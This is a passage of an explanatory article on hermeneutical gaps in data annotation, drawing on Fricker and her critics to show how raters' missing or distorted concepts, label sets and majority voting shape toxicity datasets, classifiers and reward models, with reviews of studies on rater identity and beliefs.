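# Hermeneutical gaps in data annotation: harms that raters lack the concepts to recognise

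## What is a hermeneutical gap, and how can a group of raters have one?

A hermeneutical gap is a group's lack of a concept that its members would need in order to understand a certain kind of experience or harm. ("Hermeneutical" means having to do with interpretation.) The philosopher Miranda Fricker made the idea well known with a book on how people can suffer injustice as knowers. Such gaps matter in data annotation, where people called raters or annotators attach labels such as "toxic" or "harmless" to texts, images or a chatbot's answers so that a machine-learning system can learn from them. Raters can flag only the harms they recognise, and recognising some harms takes a concept that not everybody has.

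The main case in Fricker's *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) is that of Carmita Wood, whose story Clanchy recounts in *Transparency Politics and Its Limits* (2023). Wood, a Black single mother of two, took a job in a nuclear physics laboratory at Cornell University in 1966. Five years later she became the first woman to work as an administrative assistant there, which brought her into regular contact with a distinguished professor. He brushed against her breasts while reaching for papers, and would stand where she could see him and jiggle his hand in his pocket. By 1974 the stress had given her chronic arm pain that several doctors could not relieve. She asked for a transfer, did not get one, and quit.

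When Wood applied for unemployment benefits, an official at the New York Department of Labor asked why she had left her job. She could say only that her reasons were "personal". The department rejected her claim and then her appeal. In 1975 she sought help from a former colleague, Lin Farley, and from Farley's feminist consciousness-raising group, whose members met to compare their experiences. All of them had been through something similar. They decided to hold a public speak-out but needed a name for the experience in order to advertise it, and someone suggested "sexual harassment".

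Clanchy counts at least two injustices here. The professor harassed Wood, and then the lack of a concept for the harassment kept her from making it intelligible to the official who decided about her income. The missing concept belongs to what Fricker calls hermeneutical resources, the shared concepts, words and stories people use to make sense of social experience. Wood could truthfully have said that the professor made her feel uncomfortable, but people can feel uncomfortable at work for many reasons, and the phrase leaves open whether anyone has wronged them. Fricker calls such substitutes "ill-fitting meanings".

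A better-fitting concept names an experience and also changes how people judge it. Romdenh-Romluc (2016), in *Hermeneutical injustice*, illustrates this with another of Fricker's cases, Wendy Sanford, who first heard of postnatal depression at a meeting in the late 1960s. Until then, she and her husband had blamed her for her low mood. The concept classified her feelings as a medical condition, for which support was appropriate and blame was not. Likewise, the concept of sexual harassment classifies a hand on a breast as a wrong rather than a nuisance or clumsy flirtation. Designers want a very similar judgement from raters when they ask whether a remark is harmful.

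Fricker considers a hermeneutical gap unjust, and not merely unfortunate, when hermeneutical marginalisation leads to someone "having some significant area of one's social experience obscured from collective understanding". An experience is significant in this sense when the person would benefit from others understanding it, as Wood would have. A group is hermeneutically marginalised when its members have a subordinate part, or none, in producing and spreading interpretations of social life. Romdenh-Romluc gives the example of journalists and legislators, who have a good deal of control over a culture's shared meanings, and cleaners, who have very little. She adds that affluent white men find it easier than others to enter careers like journalism and lawmaking.

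Someone with an illness that medicine has not yet identified may suffer from a gap as badly as Wood did, because friends may not believe they are ill and no doctor can treat them properly. Fricker counts this as bad luck rather than injustice, because unequal power over shared meanings did not produce the gap. In Wood's case, she argues that women's marginalisation was a significant cause. Fricker also counts as an injustice the case of Joe, a character in a novel whom the police will not take seriously when a man stalks him. But Joe is a successful science journalist, and Romdenh-Romluc objects that he should count as unlucky by Fricker's criterion.

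Several commentators doubt that Wood failed to understand what the professor was doing to her, since she took her story to a feminist group. Clanchy therefore sets that question aside and looks only at her failure to make the official understand, which hardly anyone disputes. A rater is in a position similar to the official's, judging a case by choosing from a short list of acceptable answers, without knowing the person concerned.

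In *Speak No Evil*, Beverley reads Fricker as holding that hermeneutical injustice occurs only when someone tries to make an experience intelligible and fails, with marginalisation as the background condition. On that reading, raters' lack of a concept is not in itself a hermeneutical injustice. The injustice occurs later, when a person reports a message or files a complaint and a system built on the raters' labels cannot identify the problem.

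### From a pile of text to a trained model

*Discipline and Label* (Smart, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes annotation as people making categorical judgements about text, images, video or audio to supply the "ground truth" against which developers measure an algorithm's accuracy. Annotation has several steps, and a concept can be lost at any of them. Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) document most of these steps in *ToxiREX*, for a dataset of toxic language they built from Reddit comments in six languages.

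Someone has to choose the items before raters can label them. The ToxiREX team split just under 4.5 million comments into short runs of replies and used GPT-4o, a language model that OpenAI released in 2024, to check them for hate speech. They kept only the runs it flagged, about a tenth of the total. They reasoned that this would lose little real toxicity because such models tend to flag too much. That is plausible, but no human rater saw the conversations that the model did not flag.

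The designers then write guidelines, which are the definitions, rules and examples that raters follow, and choose a label set, the list of answers a rater may give. ToxiREX first asks whether a comment might be, or might seem to someone, toxic, polarising or otherwise negative towards a group or individual. Raters can answer "Yes/Maybe" or "No", and a "No" normally ends work on that comment. Smart and colleagues point out that these instructions reflect the values of whoever orders the labels, and that raters seldom have a way to question them.

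Next, designers recruit the dataset's raters from a group of people called the rater pool. ToxiREX used three raters for each language and trained its student raters on two batches of five English threads, with a feedback meeting after each batch. To check the work, many designers mix in items whose answers they have already settled (called reference labels or gold labels) and drop raters who get too many wrong. Others measure how much raters agree with one another. On the toxicity question, the ToxiREX raters averaged 0.42 on Fleiss's kappa, a scale on which 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement.

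Several people label each item, but most training methods require a single label, so the designers combine the answers, often by majority vote. This can discard minority judgements. For roughly one ToxiREX comment in five, exactly one of the three raters answered "Yes/Maybe", and a majority vote labels all of those comments non-toxic.

Finally, the developers train a model on the resulting labels. The model may be a classifier, which assigns the same kinds of labels to new text, or a reward model, which learns from raters' comparisons of two chatbot answers to predict which answer they would prefer. The developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. In both cases, the model learns only the part of the raters' understanding of the world that the labels record.

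### Labelling workplace remarks in 1973

Suppose that a large firm in 1973 could train a model to screen what its employees say to one another. It collects 1,000 remarks and hires three raters to label each one "hostile" or "not hostile". The guidelines define a hostile remark as one in which the speaker insults, threatens or shouts at someone. Of the remarks, 100 are openly abusive and 860 are ordinary office talk. The other 40 are of the kind that Wood might have heard, such as "Have dinner with me on Friday and we'll talk about your transfer" or "Wear that skirt again tomorrow, it makes my day". None of the raters has the concept of sexual harassment.

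In the simplest version, the raters label the 100 abusive remarks "hostile" and the other 900 "not hostile", so the data record the 40 remarks as unanimously harmless. With only two labels, a rater can't record that a remark seems wrong in a way they can't explain. A remark gets the same label whether the raters looked for harm and found none or didn't know what to look for. The usual quality checks don't reveal the problem. The raters agree perfectly, and if the designers wrote the reference labels using the same stock of concepts, the raters' labels will match those too.

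A classifier trained on these labels learns that insults and threats predict "hostile", while comments on a subordinate's clothes and invitations tied to a promotion predict "not hostile". It has 40 examples of the latter and no counterexample, so it will probably be confident. Testing it on 200 remarks held back from training won't expose the problem, because the same raters labelled those remarks, and the model can score 100 per cent. If the firm then uses it to sort complaints, it will label a complaint like Wood's "not hostile", even if everyone who built and used it meant well.

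A rater who has sat in a group like Farley's, and so has the concept, would label the dinner invitation "hostile". If she joined the pool, the two other raters would disagree and the majority vote would discard her label. Worse, her disagreement on exactly these remarks would look like carelessness to anyone watching the agreement scores, and the firm might well stop giving her work.

Real raters would produce messier labels than this. Some people in 1973 would have disliked the remark about the skirt and called it hostile because it was crude. That label is roughly right, though the concept of crudeness doesn't fit the harm well. Raters would probably produce a dataset that marks coarse remarks as hostile but misses polite ones, including the dinner invitation, even though a woman's job depends on it.

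With a reward model, the same gap shapes the advice a chatbot gives. Suppose raters compare two replies to a woman who describes the professor's behaviour. One suggests that she laugh it off and avoid being alone with him, and the other tells her that he is wronging her and that she has grounds for complaint. Raters without the concept may well find the second reply overwrought and prefer the first, which the chatbot then learns to give. Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed (2024), in *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI*, call this sort of failure "generative hermeneutical ignorance": a model erases or misportrays marginalised groups because it lacks cultural understanding, and the preferences of the raters who helped to tune it do not reveal the fault. They illustrate the problem with Midjourney images that put the same beaming American smile on Native Americans and feudal Japanese warriors, but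 do not measure it. They credit De Proost and Pozzi (2023) with an earlier study of hermeneutical ignorance in conversational AI.

### Other reasons for the same label

A missing concept is only one reason a rater might label the dinner invitation "not hostile". There are at least four others, and they call for different remedies.

Prejudice against a speaker is different from a hermeneutical gap. Suppose that the item is Wood's own complaint, and that the rater knows what harassment is but does not believe a woman like her. Fricker calls this testimonial injustice. Kay and colleagues explain that testimonial injustice concerns how much credibility people assign to a speaker, while hermeneutical injustice concerns which interpretive resources are available. Their example of the testimonial kind is Flint, Michigan, where the authorities repeatedly dismissed residents who reported discoloured,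 foul-smelling tap water. Everyone involved had the concept of polluted water. If the complaint had a different name on it, a prejudiced rater might change the label, but a rater without the concept would have no reason to.

Inattention is a more ordinary reason for missing a harm. The rater has the concept but overlooks the harm after reading hundreds of remarks. A second look usually helps. Schouten and colleagues had their English raters review 47 comments in which all three had found a toxic implication. The raters attributed some of their disagreements to error, in 2 to 21 per cent of cases depending on the question. They could see one another's answers during the review, so their colleagues' readings may have contributed to some of the corrections.

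A rater may also be ignorant of a fact or a dialect. The rater may not know that the man who proposes dinner also decides on transfers, or that a remark contains a slur from a variety of English the rater doesn't speak. A note or a glossary would fix this. Beverley similarly distinguishes a missing concept from a failure of belief, such as not working out something already implicit in the concepts one has. He argues that "sexual harassment" cannot have been implicit in the concepts people had by 1974, because Wood's case would then be a failure of belief and not a hermeneutical injustice. But this assumes what is in question. The words "unwanted", "sexual" and "boss" were all available, and it isn't obvious how to tell a missing concept from a thought that people had the concepts for but hadn't put together. For labelling, a rough test may be enough. A missing fact usually changes the label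 of one item, or of the items that contain a particular word, while a missing concept changes the labels of a whole class of items that share no particular word.

A rater can also disagree without having a gap. She may know what sexual harassment is and be able to explain why others would see it in one dinner invitation between adults, but think that the invitation does not amount to it. In the ToxiREX review, most of the disagreements that remained after the raters had corrected errors and set aside compatible answers were of this type. The raters gave different answers but still accepted that the others' answers rested on a valid understanding of the comment, which someone without the relevant concept would find hard to do.

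The label alone is not enough to tell these cases apart. That takes something more, such as a second pass, an added fact, or the rater's reasons in their own words. ToxiREX asks raters to write down what a comment implies, but only if they have already answered that it might be toxic. It therefore collects no reasons from the raters who saw nothing toxic, and theirs are the reasons needed here.

### Who does the labelling now

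Most annotation workers live in the Global South and often earn poverty wages, according to Smart and colleagues, though reliable numbers are scarce because companies treat them as proprietary. These workers apply social categories that come from richer Western countries, so their concepts may not match the designers'. A rater may miss what the designers have in mind, or may see something for which the designers have provided no label.

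Few datasets report whether their raters have any first-hand experience of the harm that they are labelling. ToxiREX does. Of its 17 raters, 11 answered "None" when asked about having been the target of toxic language, five reported some experience of it, and one left the question blank. The distribution across languages matters more than the total, since each comment gets three votes:

| Language of the comments | Raters who report having been targets | Raters who answer "None" | Blank |
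|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| English | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Spanish | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Turkish | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Arabic | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| German | 2 | 1 | 0 |

(One person labelled both Dutch and English, so appears twice.) German is the only language in which the raters who report such experience could carry a majority vote by themselves. The table supports few other conclusions. Twelve of the 17 raters are students and the rest are university staff or doctoral candidates, so they do not represent the industry. Raters who have been targets may also lack the concept. Every woman in Farley's group had the experience before any of them had the term, and standpoint theorists, who study how social position bears on knowledge, mostly hold that people have to work out such an understanding.

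The human raters also did only a small part of the labelling. They labelled just under 3,000 comments, which are used to test models. GPT-4o labelled the roughly 125,000 comments in the training set, and Schouten and colleagues then trained a smaller model on its labels. This raises a worry because, as *Equity Bias* (2026) argues, models trained on culturally dominant data inherit blind spots that obscure other perspectives. In ToxiREX, GPT-4o found no toxic implication in 14 of the 47 English comments where all three human raters had found one. This small comparison gives some indication of how much such a labeller misses, but not why.

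## What kinds of gap are there, and who lacks the concept in each?

A rater may lack a concept because nobody has thought of it yet, or because she has never talked to the people who use it. In 2007 Fricker mostly wrote as if a gap affected everyone. She described the lack of a concept of sexual harassment as "a collective disadvantage more or less shared by all" (quoted in Bartlett, *Children and Marginalization*, 2022). Her critics replied that some people often do have the concept, and that it matters who they are.

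Goetze (2018), in *Hermeneutical Dissent and the Species of Hermeneutical Injustice*, traces much of the dispute to Fricker's phrase "the collective hermeneutical resource". José Medina took it to mean the concepts of all groups pooled together. Rebecca Mason and Kristie Dotson took it to mean the only concepts there are. On both readings, if the collective resource lacks a concept, nobody has it. Fricker answered in 2016 that she meant only the concepts that just about anyone can use and expect others to understand. On her reading, the collective resource can lack a concept because a single group lacks it. If the raters all come from that group, they will miss the harm even though people in other groups have the concept.

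Gaps can also occur at different stages. In *Surfacing and Applying Meaning*, a study of LGBTQ+ people in Taiwan, Chen, Chang and colleagues (2026) use Milano and Prunkl's distinction between forming a concept, gaining access to it and applying it. Members of a Reddit forum for bisexual people, for instance, have formed their own terms, jokes and memes for experiences that outsiders misread. But others may not take up a concept that a group has formed. Asexual people in Taiwan still face ostracism, although several websites explain asexuality to Taiwanese readers. Someone who has come across a concept may also not think of it when a case turns up. Labelling adds another step, because a rater who applies a concept still has to record the result.

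### Nobody has formed the concept

Goetze calls the most complete kind of gap "effacement". The person who has the experience lacks the concept, and so does everyone she tries to explain it to. Goetze puts Wood in this position before the meeting where the women found their term. The imaginary firm of 1973 would be in the same position if nobody it could have hired had the concept either.

Drawing on Wittgenstein, Goetze doubts that one person could have the concept alone. Someone who invents a private term can't be sure that she is using it for the same thing each time, and the term gets a definite meaning only when a community uses it and tacitly agrees on when it applies. An exception might be the last member of an indigenous culture, whose neighbours do not share his understanding of hunting. His concepts came from a community, so they are definite enough, though with nobody to talk to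 he may gradually lose his grasp of them. If Goetze is right, a lone rater with a vague sense that something is wrong with a class of remarks would probably label them inconsistently, flagging one and later passing another that is nearly identical.

Showing that one's acquaintances lack a concept is much easier than showing that everyone does. Berenstain (2020), in *White Feminist Gaslighting*, objects that Fricker's account of the harassment case leaves out the work of women of colour against workplace harassment, including the contributions of Black feminists, as well as the experience of working-class women of colour. Berenstain calls this "structural gaslighting", meaning conceptual work that obscures how structures of oppression produce harms. Fricker explains Wood's difficulty by the marginalisation of women, and Berenstain also accuses her of analysing oppression along one axis at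 a time, for example sex without race.

People can fight harassment without having a general concept of it, so the objection does not settle whether the concept existed before 1975, but it does make it hard to be confident that it didn't. Goetze's claim that no community had yet "fully captured" the experience relies on Susan Brownmiller's memoir of the women's movement, and Brownmiller could report what her own circle knew far better than what farm workers or hotel cleaners said to one another. Dataset designers usually know even less than Brownmiller did about which concepts other groups have. When their raters unanimously pass an item, the designers learn something about those raters but very little about whether anyone else has the concept.

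### The affected community has it and the raters do not

Goetze uses "hermeneutical dissent" for cases where a marginalised group has developed its own concepts that the wider society lacks. The main example is Tyler Ford, a writer who is agender (has no gender). Many people in LGBTQ+ communities understand this, but Ford writes that strangers are often desperate to find out what genitalia Ford has, as though that would settle Ford's gender.

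Mason (2011), in *Two Kinds of Unknowing*, argues that Fricker mistakes the concepts of dominant groups for collective ones, and so overlooks the bad habits that keep a gap open among the powerful when other people are already offering a better interpretation. Medina (2012), in *Hermeneutical injustice and polyphonic contextualism*, likewise asks philosophers to look at coexisting interpretive communities. His case, as Bartlett summarises it, is white ignorance, in which people of colour develop concepts for their own exclusion that most white people lack. Bartlett suggests "microaggression" and "structural racism" as examples. Medina finds this lopsided because white people lack the knowledge but other people suffer the wrong.

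Goetze thinks Ford suffers a hermeneutical injustice even though Ford has no doubt about the experience, because the basic harm is that an important experience is unintelligible at some crucial moment, either to the person who has it or to someone they need to tell. Wood suffered the first kind of failure, on Fricker's account, and Ford suffers the second.

An example from Fricker, which Goetze retells, shows how this might look in labelling. Black migrants who came to Britain from the Commonwealth after the Second World War saw themselves as British citizens claiming their rights. White Britons often saw only a question of whether to accept them. Suppose that raters in 1955 had to label the remark "We have been very generous in letting them stay". A white rater might well have called it friendly. A Black rater might have called it an insult, since citizens don't need permission to stay.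 If a pool included a few such raters, they would repeatedly disagree with the others about this sort of remark, while agreeing about ordinary abuse. Without them, the labels would look the same as if nobody in Britain had the idea of a Black British citizen.

However, the people who suffer a harm are not always the ones who have the concept for it. Goetze asks whether the person herself has the concept, whether her own social group has it, and whether another group she speaks to has it. Of the eight possible combinations of answers, Goetze discards the two in which her own group has the concept but she does not, and names the other six. Sanford went through several of these. At first, neither she nor her conservative friends had the concept of postnatal depression, though feminists did. Goetze imagines that once Sanford had learned it, she would have gone home to a husband who found it unintelligible.

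In other cases, a professional, such as a lawyer or social worker, has concepts that the victim lacks. Bartlett discusses examples from Katharine Jenkins's work on rape and domestic abuse and Arlene Lo's on child abuse. He accepts these cases but doubts that the professional ever has all the relevant concepts, because the victim grasps the fear, shame or betrayal in a way that an outsider can't. A social worker and a survivor might therefore flag the same message but understand the harm differently.

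The two discarded combinations matter more for labelling than for Goetze. If some members of a group lack its concepts, a philosopher can redraw the group to include only those who have them. A company that recruits raters through a tick-box form can't do that, because the form records whether raters belong to the group but not whether they have learned its concepts.

### Whose exclusion caused the gap?

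Fricker holds that a hermeneutical injustice results from the marginalisation of a group the victim belongs to. Clanchy (2023), in *Whose Hermeneutical Marginalization?*, argues that the marginalisation of any group is enough. This would explain what is unjust about the case of Joe, a stalked journalist, which puzzled Romdenh-Romluc. Fricker's own explanation is that the police officer marginalises Joe by trivialising his complaint. Clanchy replies that the officer does this only near the end of their telephone call, after Joe has failed to make himself understood.

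Clanchy's alternative begins by explaining why the word "stalking" would not have helped Joe. In 1976 it first appeared in print for the pursuit of people, in a newspaper report on a serial killer. Film reviewers then applied it to horror films such as *Halloween*, and in 1990 California passed the first American law against stalking, after a fan murdered an actress. Men directed the films and dominated both the newspapers and the legislature. An officer whose idea of stalking came from this history might infer that a man who is neither famous nor in obvious danger of murder can't have a stalker. Women, who are the majority of stalking victims, would have had more reason to develop a better concept if they had been in a position to. On this account, their exclusion incidentally harmed Joe.

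The history of the word is well documented, but its effect on the officer's thinking is conjecture, and the officer is a character in a novel. Clanchy's other case is clearer. Smith suffers what Wood suffered, in the same years, and an official turns down his claim for the same reason. It would be odd to call Wood's treatment an injustice and Smith's bad luck. To the objection that a man who had helped to keep women out of journalism would deserve to be misunderstood, Clanchy replies that he should answer for it in some other way, since nobody gains when the police fail to understand a stalking victim.

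A gap in a dataset can therefore harm people other than those whose exclusion produced it. A classifier that can't recognise harassment will reject Smith's complaint as well as Wood's. Designers who test it only on complaints from women may notice the fault, but they will underestimate how many people it affects.

### Others have met the concept and refuse it

In the cases so far, people lack the concept because they have not come across it. Pohlhaus (2012), in *Relational Knowing and Epistemic Injustice*, describes people in dominant positions who refuse to acknowledge concepts that marginalised people have developed from their own experience. She calls this "willful hermeneutical ignorance". Her argument combines the facts that people's social position affects what they have reason to notice and that they depend on one another for concepts. Someone whose position has never required him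 to understand a certain harm can reject the concept for it and lose little by it. Pohlhaus develops the idea through the trial in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, where a white jury convicts Tom Robinson, a Black man, of a rape he did not commit. Fricker had treated the jurors mainly as people who wrongly disbelieve him.

Dotson uses "contributory injustice" for what such a refusal does to the other party, who can't add her account of her own experience to what the community knows. Clanchy (2026), in *Against hermeneutical gatekeeping*, finds the same harm in contributory and hermeneutical injustice, since in both a person needs somebody to understand something about her and has no concept that will convey it. The cause is marginalisation in hermeneutical injustice and the hearer's refusal in contributory injustice. A group could therefore gain prominent positions in journalism, law and the universities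 and still meet people who won't use its concepts.

Clanchy takes one example from Ezgi Sertler's work on asylum in the United States. Immigration judges there usually recognise genital mutilation as persecution of women, but women who have fled domestic violence often struggle to get the same recognition. Sertler's explanation is that domestic violence is common in the United States, so recognising it as persecution would call the country's moral superiority into question. Clanchy also discusses non-binary patients at English gender clinics. If a doctor there fails to understand them today, Clanchy thinks the doctor is more likely to be refusing to than to lack the concepts, because the ideas are now easy to find and doctors in this field ought to be looking for them.

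These suspicions are reasonable, but they are hardly proof. A doctor who hasn't read something they should have may be lazy rather than unwilling, and a judge may have a legal reason to read "persecution" narrowly. Refusing a concept is also different from rejecting it after a fair hearing. Goetze wants hearers to be humble about their own concepts and to understand a new one before they criticise it, but does not ask them to accept every new one.

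In an annotation project, the refusal may well come from the people who write the guidelines. Suppose disabled users write to a platform to explain what is wrong with "You'd be so pretty without the wheelchair". The policy team reads the letter and leaves its definition of abuse unchanged. The raters then pass the remark because the guidelines give them no reason to flag it. Only the letter and what the team wrote about it would distinguish this team from one that had never heard the complaint. A rater can refuse too. If she reads a clear explanation of the harm, describes it correctly and still passes every example, she has access to the concept, but she may be unwilling to use it, or she may have thought about it and disagree.

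### A distorting concept gets in first

People can know what a concept means and still fail to use it where it applies. The philosopher Arianna Falbo gives the example of someone who knows what fruit is but denies that an avocado is one, because people eat avocados in savoury dishes. Her main case is Brock Turner, a Stanford student and competitive swimmer who sexually assaulted Chanel Miller while she was unconscious. Everyone concerned had the concept of a rapist, but some of them pictured rapists as monsters who lurk in car parks and thought of Turner as a golden boy. A friend wrote to the judge that Turner was not a monster, and after Turner was convicted, the judge sentenced him to six months in jail. Falbo argues that the idea of the golden boy overrode the more accurate concept, or kept people from applying it at all. This did not happen to everyone, since the court convicted him.

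Bartlett reports a related argument by Jenkins about myths. Jenkins uses Sally Haslanger's distinction between manifest concepts, which people state openly, and operative concepts, which can be inferred from what people do. The law's definition of domestic abuse is a manifest concept. Many people's operative concepts are narrower, because they don't think that abuse can be purely psychological or that a husband can rape his wife.

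The distinction also applies to annotation, where the guidelines state the manifest concept and the labels reveal the operative one. Suppose the guidelines say that domestic abuse includes controlling a partner's movements. A rater repeats this correctly in a quiz, then flags "I'll break your arm" but not "Send me your location again, I only ask because I love you". Her mistakes would cluster on cases that don't fit the popular picture of abuse, and she might flag the second message if it came from a stranger. Prejudice about whom to believe can produce a similar pattern, and Falbo expects the two problems to go together, since people who can't see Turner as a rapist will also find it harder to believe Miller.

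The guidelines may themselves be wrong. Bartlett points out that official definitions tend to leave out the victim's experience because they are meant to be neutral legal or diagnostic instruments. A rater who departs from such a definition may be following a myth, or may have noticed something the definition omits.

Falbo presents Turner's case as a hermeneutical injustice without a gap, since no concept is missing. Clanchy thinks this takes Fricker's idea of a gap too narrowly, and adopts Rachel Fraser's account, on which a concept fits when the hearer will draw the conclusions that the speaker needs from it. Joe used the word "harassing", but the officer inferred that nobody was harassing him because there had been no violence, threats or damage. Clanchy's later paper gives a similar example from Sara McKinnon's research on asylum, in which some immigration judges concluded that lesbian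 refugees who had once married men could not be gay. McKinnon argues that the judges' idea of being gay came overwhelmingly from the lives of gay men.

If a gap means that no available concept fits, then Joe and the refugees face one, and Miller arguably does too. This is partly a dispute about the word "gap", but it matters in practice. A designer who hears that raters have a gap may assume that they need a definition, which these raters already have.

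### The raters see the harm and cannot record it

Fricker and her critics write about people who fail or refuse to understand a harm. Extending their theory to annotation adds another case, which can arise when raters understand the harm but the label set has no option that expresses it.

Two of Clanchy's examples come close. The officer who takes Joe's call asks him seven set questions, including whether the man has hurt him, threatened him, tried to blackmail him or used obscene language. Joe truthfully answers no to all seven, and the officer tells him it is not a police matter. In Ken Loach's film *I, Daniel Blake*, a carpenter recovering from a heart attack applies for a sickness benefit. The assessor asks whether he can walk unassisted, raise his arms above his head and dial a telephone number. He can, so she finds him fit for work.

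Clanchy blames the officer's concept of harassment in one case and the assessor's refusal to listen in the other, but concedes that the assessor might only be pretending not to understand. Even if both had understood perfectly and wanted to help, they would still have had a list of questions to which the honest answer was no.

Suppose that three raters all recognise the message about the partner's location as an attempt at control, but their only options are "insult", "threat", "sexual content" and "none of these". One chooses "threat" because it is the nearest, another chooses "none of these" because it is literally true, and the third settles on "insult". No two of them choose the same label, although they all understand the message in the same way, and anyone who looked only at the agreement scores might conclude that the concept was hopelessly subjective. If the labels were "harmful"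 and "harmless", the raters could all record that the message was harmful, but not what the harm was.

Whether this counts as a hermeneutical injustice depends on whose understanding matters. In a 2013 passage that Bartlett quotes, Fricker allows for a person who understands exactly what is happening to her, as does her community, but who can't get it across to the relevant institutions. An institution that knows about harm only through its label set is much like those institutions, even if all its raters would have understood her. The consequences are worst under what Clanchy calls "hermeneutical gatekeeping", where people must make themselves understood to get something they need. A complaints system would be such a gatekeeper if staff read only the messages that a classifier had flagged.

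### What each kind of gap would look like in the labels

A dataset can contain several of these situations, and a concept can move from one to another over the years as people form it, spread it and resist it. The patterns in the table follow from the definitions and are not measurements. Raters could unanimously label items "harmless" in any of the situations in the table, including the last, where they may all choose "none of these".

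| Kind of gap | Who has the concept | Pattern to expect in the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has formed the concept | Nobody, or at most one person with an uncertain grip on it | "Harmless" for a whole class of items, with a few stray flags that the same rater does not repeat |
| Only some communities have it | Often the people affected, sometimes another group such as social workers | A few raters flag the same items again and again; if the pool includes no concept-holders, "harmless" throughout |
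| Others refuse it | The people affected; others have met it and will not use it | "Harmless" even after raters have read an explanation, or because the guidelines leave the harm out |
| A distorting concept displaces it | Nearly everyone, at least as a definition | Flags on stereotypical cases and misses on the rest; labels change with details such as who is speaking |
| The label set has no place for it | The raters | Scattered labels or heavy use of "none of these", with similar explanations wherever raters can write comments |

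## Does it matter who does the labelling?

If some groups have concepts that others lack, raters from different groups should label some items differently. Researchers have been testing this for about ten years, mostly with hateful or "toxic" posts in English. They often find a difference, but it tends to be small on average. Outsiders sometimes miss harm, but they also flag posts that members of the targeted group consider harmless.

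### Activists, crowd workers and members of targeted groups

Waseem (2016), in *Are You a Racist or Am I Seeing Things?*, recruited feminist and anti-racist activists to label 6,909 tweets as racist, sexist, both or neither, then had workers on CrowdFlower, a crowdsourcing site, label the same tweets. The activists flagged about 15 per cent of the tweets, compared with 26 per cent for a majority vote of the crowd workers, even though the activists presumably had more of the relevant concepts. When the crowd workers all agreed, their labels were much closer to the activists' (a kappa of 0.70, compared with 0.34 for the majority vote).

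However, the activists could skip tweets they were unsure about, and the crowd workers never saw those tweets, so the comparison leaves out what may have been the hardest cases. Activists also differ from crowd workers in their politics and training, so this compares expertise more than identity.

Later studies compared raters by identity. Larimore and colleagues (2021) found that white and non-white raters judged tweets differently, particularly on topics such as police brutality and anti-racist politics, according to *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Rosen and colleagues, 2022). The 2022 study was much larger. A contractor recruited three pools of Americans aged 18 to 35: African American raters, LGBTQ raters, and a control pool of people who were neither. Five raters from each pool labelled each of 25,500 comments from news sites. A third of the comments mentioned African Americans,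 a third mentioned LGBTQ people, and the rest mentioned neither.

On average the pools hardly differed. The control pool's odds of calling a comment toxic were 0.957 times those of the LGBTQ pool. If the LGBTQ pool called 200 comments in 1,000 toxic, the control pool would call about 193 toxic. The control pool and the African American pool did not differ significantly in their toxicity ratings. African American raters were slightly more likely than the control pool to see attacks on someone's identity, and slightly less likely to see insults. The biggest gap was on threats, where the control pool's odds were 0.71 times those of the African American pool.

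The pools disagreed more than these averages suggest. On about one comment in eight, the control pool's mean toxicity rating differed from the African American pool's by at least one point on a four-point scale, and it differed that much from the LGBTQ pool's on almost the same share of comments. Of these comments, 71 per cent mentioned an identity, compared with about half of the comments on which the two means were identical. The disagreements went in both directions about equally, so they largely cancelled out in the totals. A designer who compared only how often each pool flags comments would conclude that it scarcely matters who does the labelling.

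Some of that disagreement must be chance, since five raters is a small panel. Recruitment could also have reduced the real differences. Candidates had to score at least 75 per cent on a quiz with fixed answers, which may have excluded people with unusual ideas of toxicity, although Goyal and colleagues left ambiguous examples about the two groups out of the quiz.

### What raters believe

*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) measured raters' beliefs as well as their identities. In the first of two studies, 641 Americans (85 per cent white and 13 per cent Black) rated 15 posts for offensiveness and racism. Five of the posts were anti-Black but contained no swearing. One of these read "Where is white history month? Why can't I have white pride day?" The raters then filled in questionnaires about their attitudes, including a standard scale of racist beliefs that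 covers denial of racial inequality and resentment of minorities.

Black raters gave the anti-Black posts an average offensiveness score of 3.85 out of 5, and white raters gave them 3.59. This difference is modest (d = 0.30, or a little under a third of a standard deviation), and the two groups' ratings of racism did not differ significantly. Raters' beliefs mattered much more. Those who scored higher for racist beliefs found the posts less offensive (r = −0.51) and less racist (r = −0.57), where r is a correlation from −1 to 1. Expressed as a correlation, the difference in offensiveness ratings between Black and white raters is only about 0.1, partly because so few of the raters were Black.

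This comparison probably overstates the influence of beliefs somewhat. Someone who denies in a questionnaire that racial inequality exists and sees nothing wrong with a call for a white pride day may be expressing the same opinion twice. Still, a second study of 173 raters and 571 posts also linked racist beliefs to lower ratings of anti-Black posts.

Conservative raters and those who scored high for racist beliefs were also more likely than others to call posts in African American English toxic. The same people may therefore see less harm in hostility towards Black people and more harm in the way some Black people write.

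*How Crowd Worker Factors Influence* (2023) reports that attitudes play a similar role in judgements of misogyny. Among 109 people who labelled tweets, political leanings, personality and sexist attitudes affected both how many tweets a rater flagged and how well the rater agreed with experts. PsyPost's *Is psychology getting race wrong?* describes a Harvard study by Martinez, in which racial categories did not reliably predict who would agree on which tweets were racist. People of all backgrounds tended to rate the more aggressive tweets as more racist, and individual characteristics partly explained the disagreements. The raters in the imaginary firm of 1973 also had no trouble recognising aggressive wording.

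### Missed harm and amplified harm

*ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) collected about 40,000 labels on 6,822 posts, each about one of eight groups: Asian, Black, Jewish, Latino, LGBTQ+, Mexican and Muslim people, and women. Three raters who belong to the group (in-group raters) and three who don't (out-group raters) labelled each post. The team recruited 828 raters in the United States through Prolific, a website for finding research participants.

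All the posts were machine-generated. The team took 2,520 statements from Toxigen, a collection of remarks about minorities, and balanced them so that about half were toxic by Toxigen's own scores. They then had GPT-4o write two short Reddit discussions around each statement, one hostile and one benign. After in-group raters checked the discussions for realism, 4,302 remained. The 6,822 posts are these discussions plus the original statements, so many of the 2,520 statements appear two or three times in different settings.

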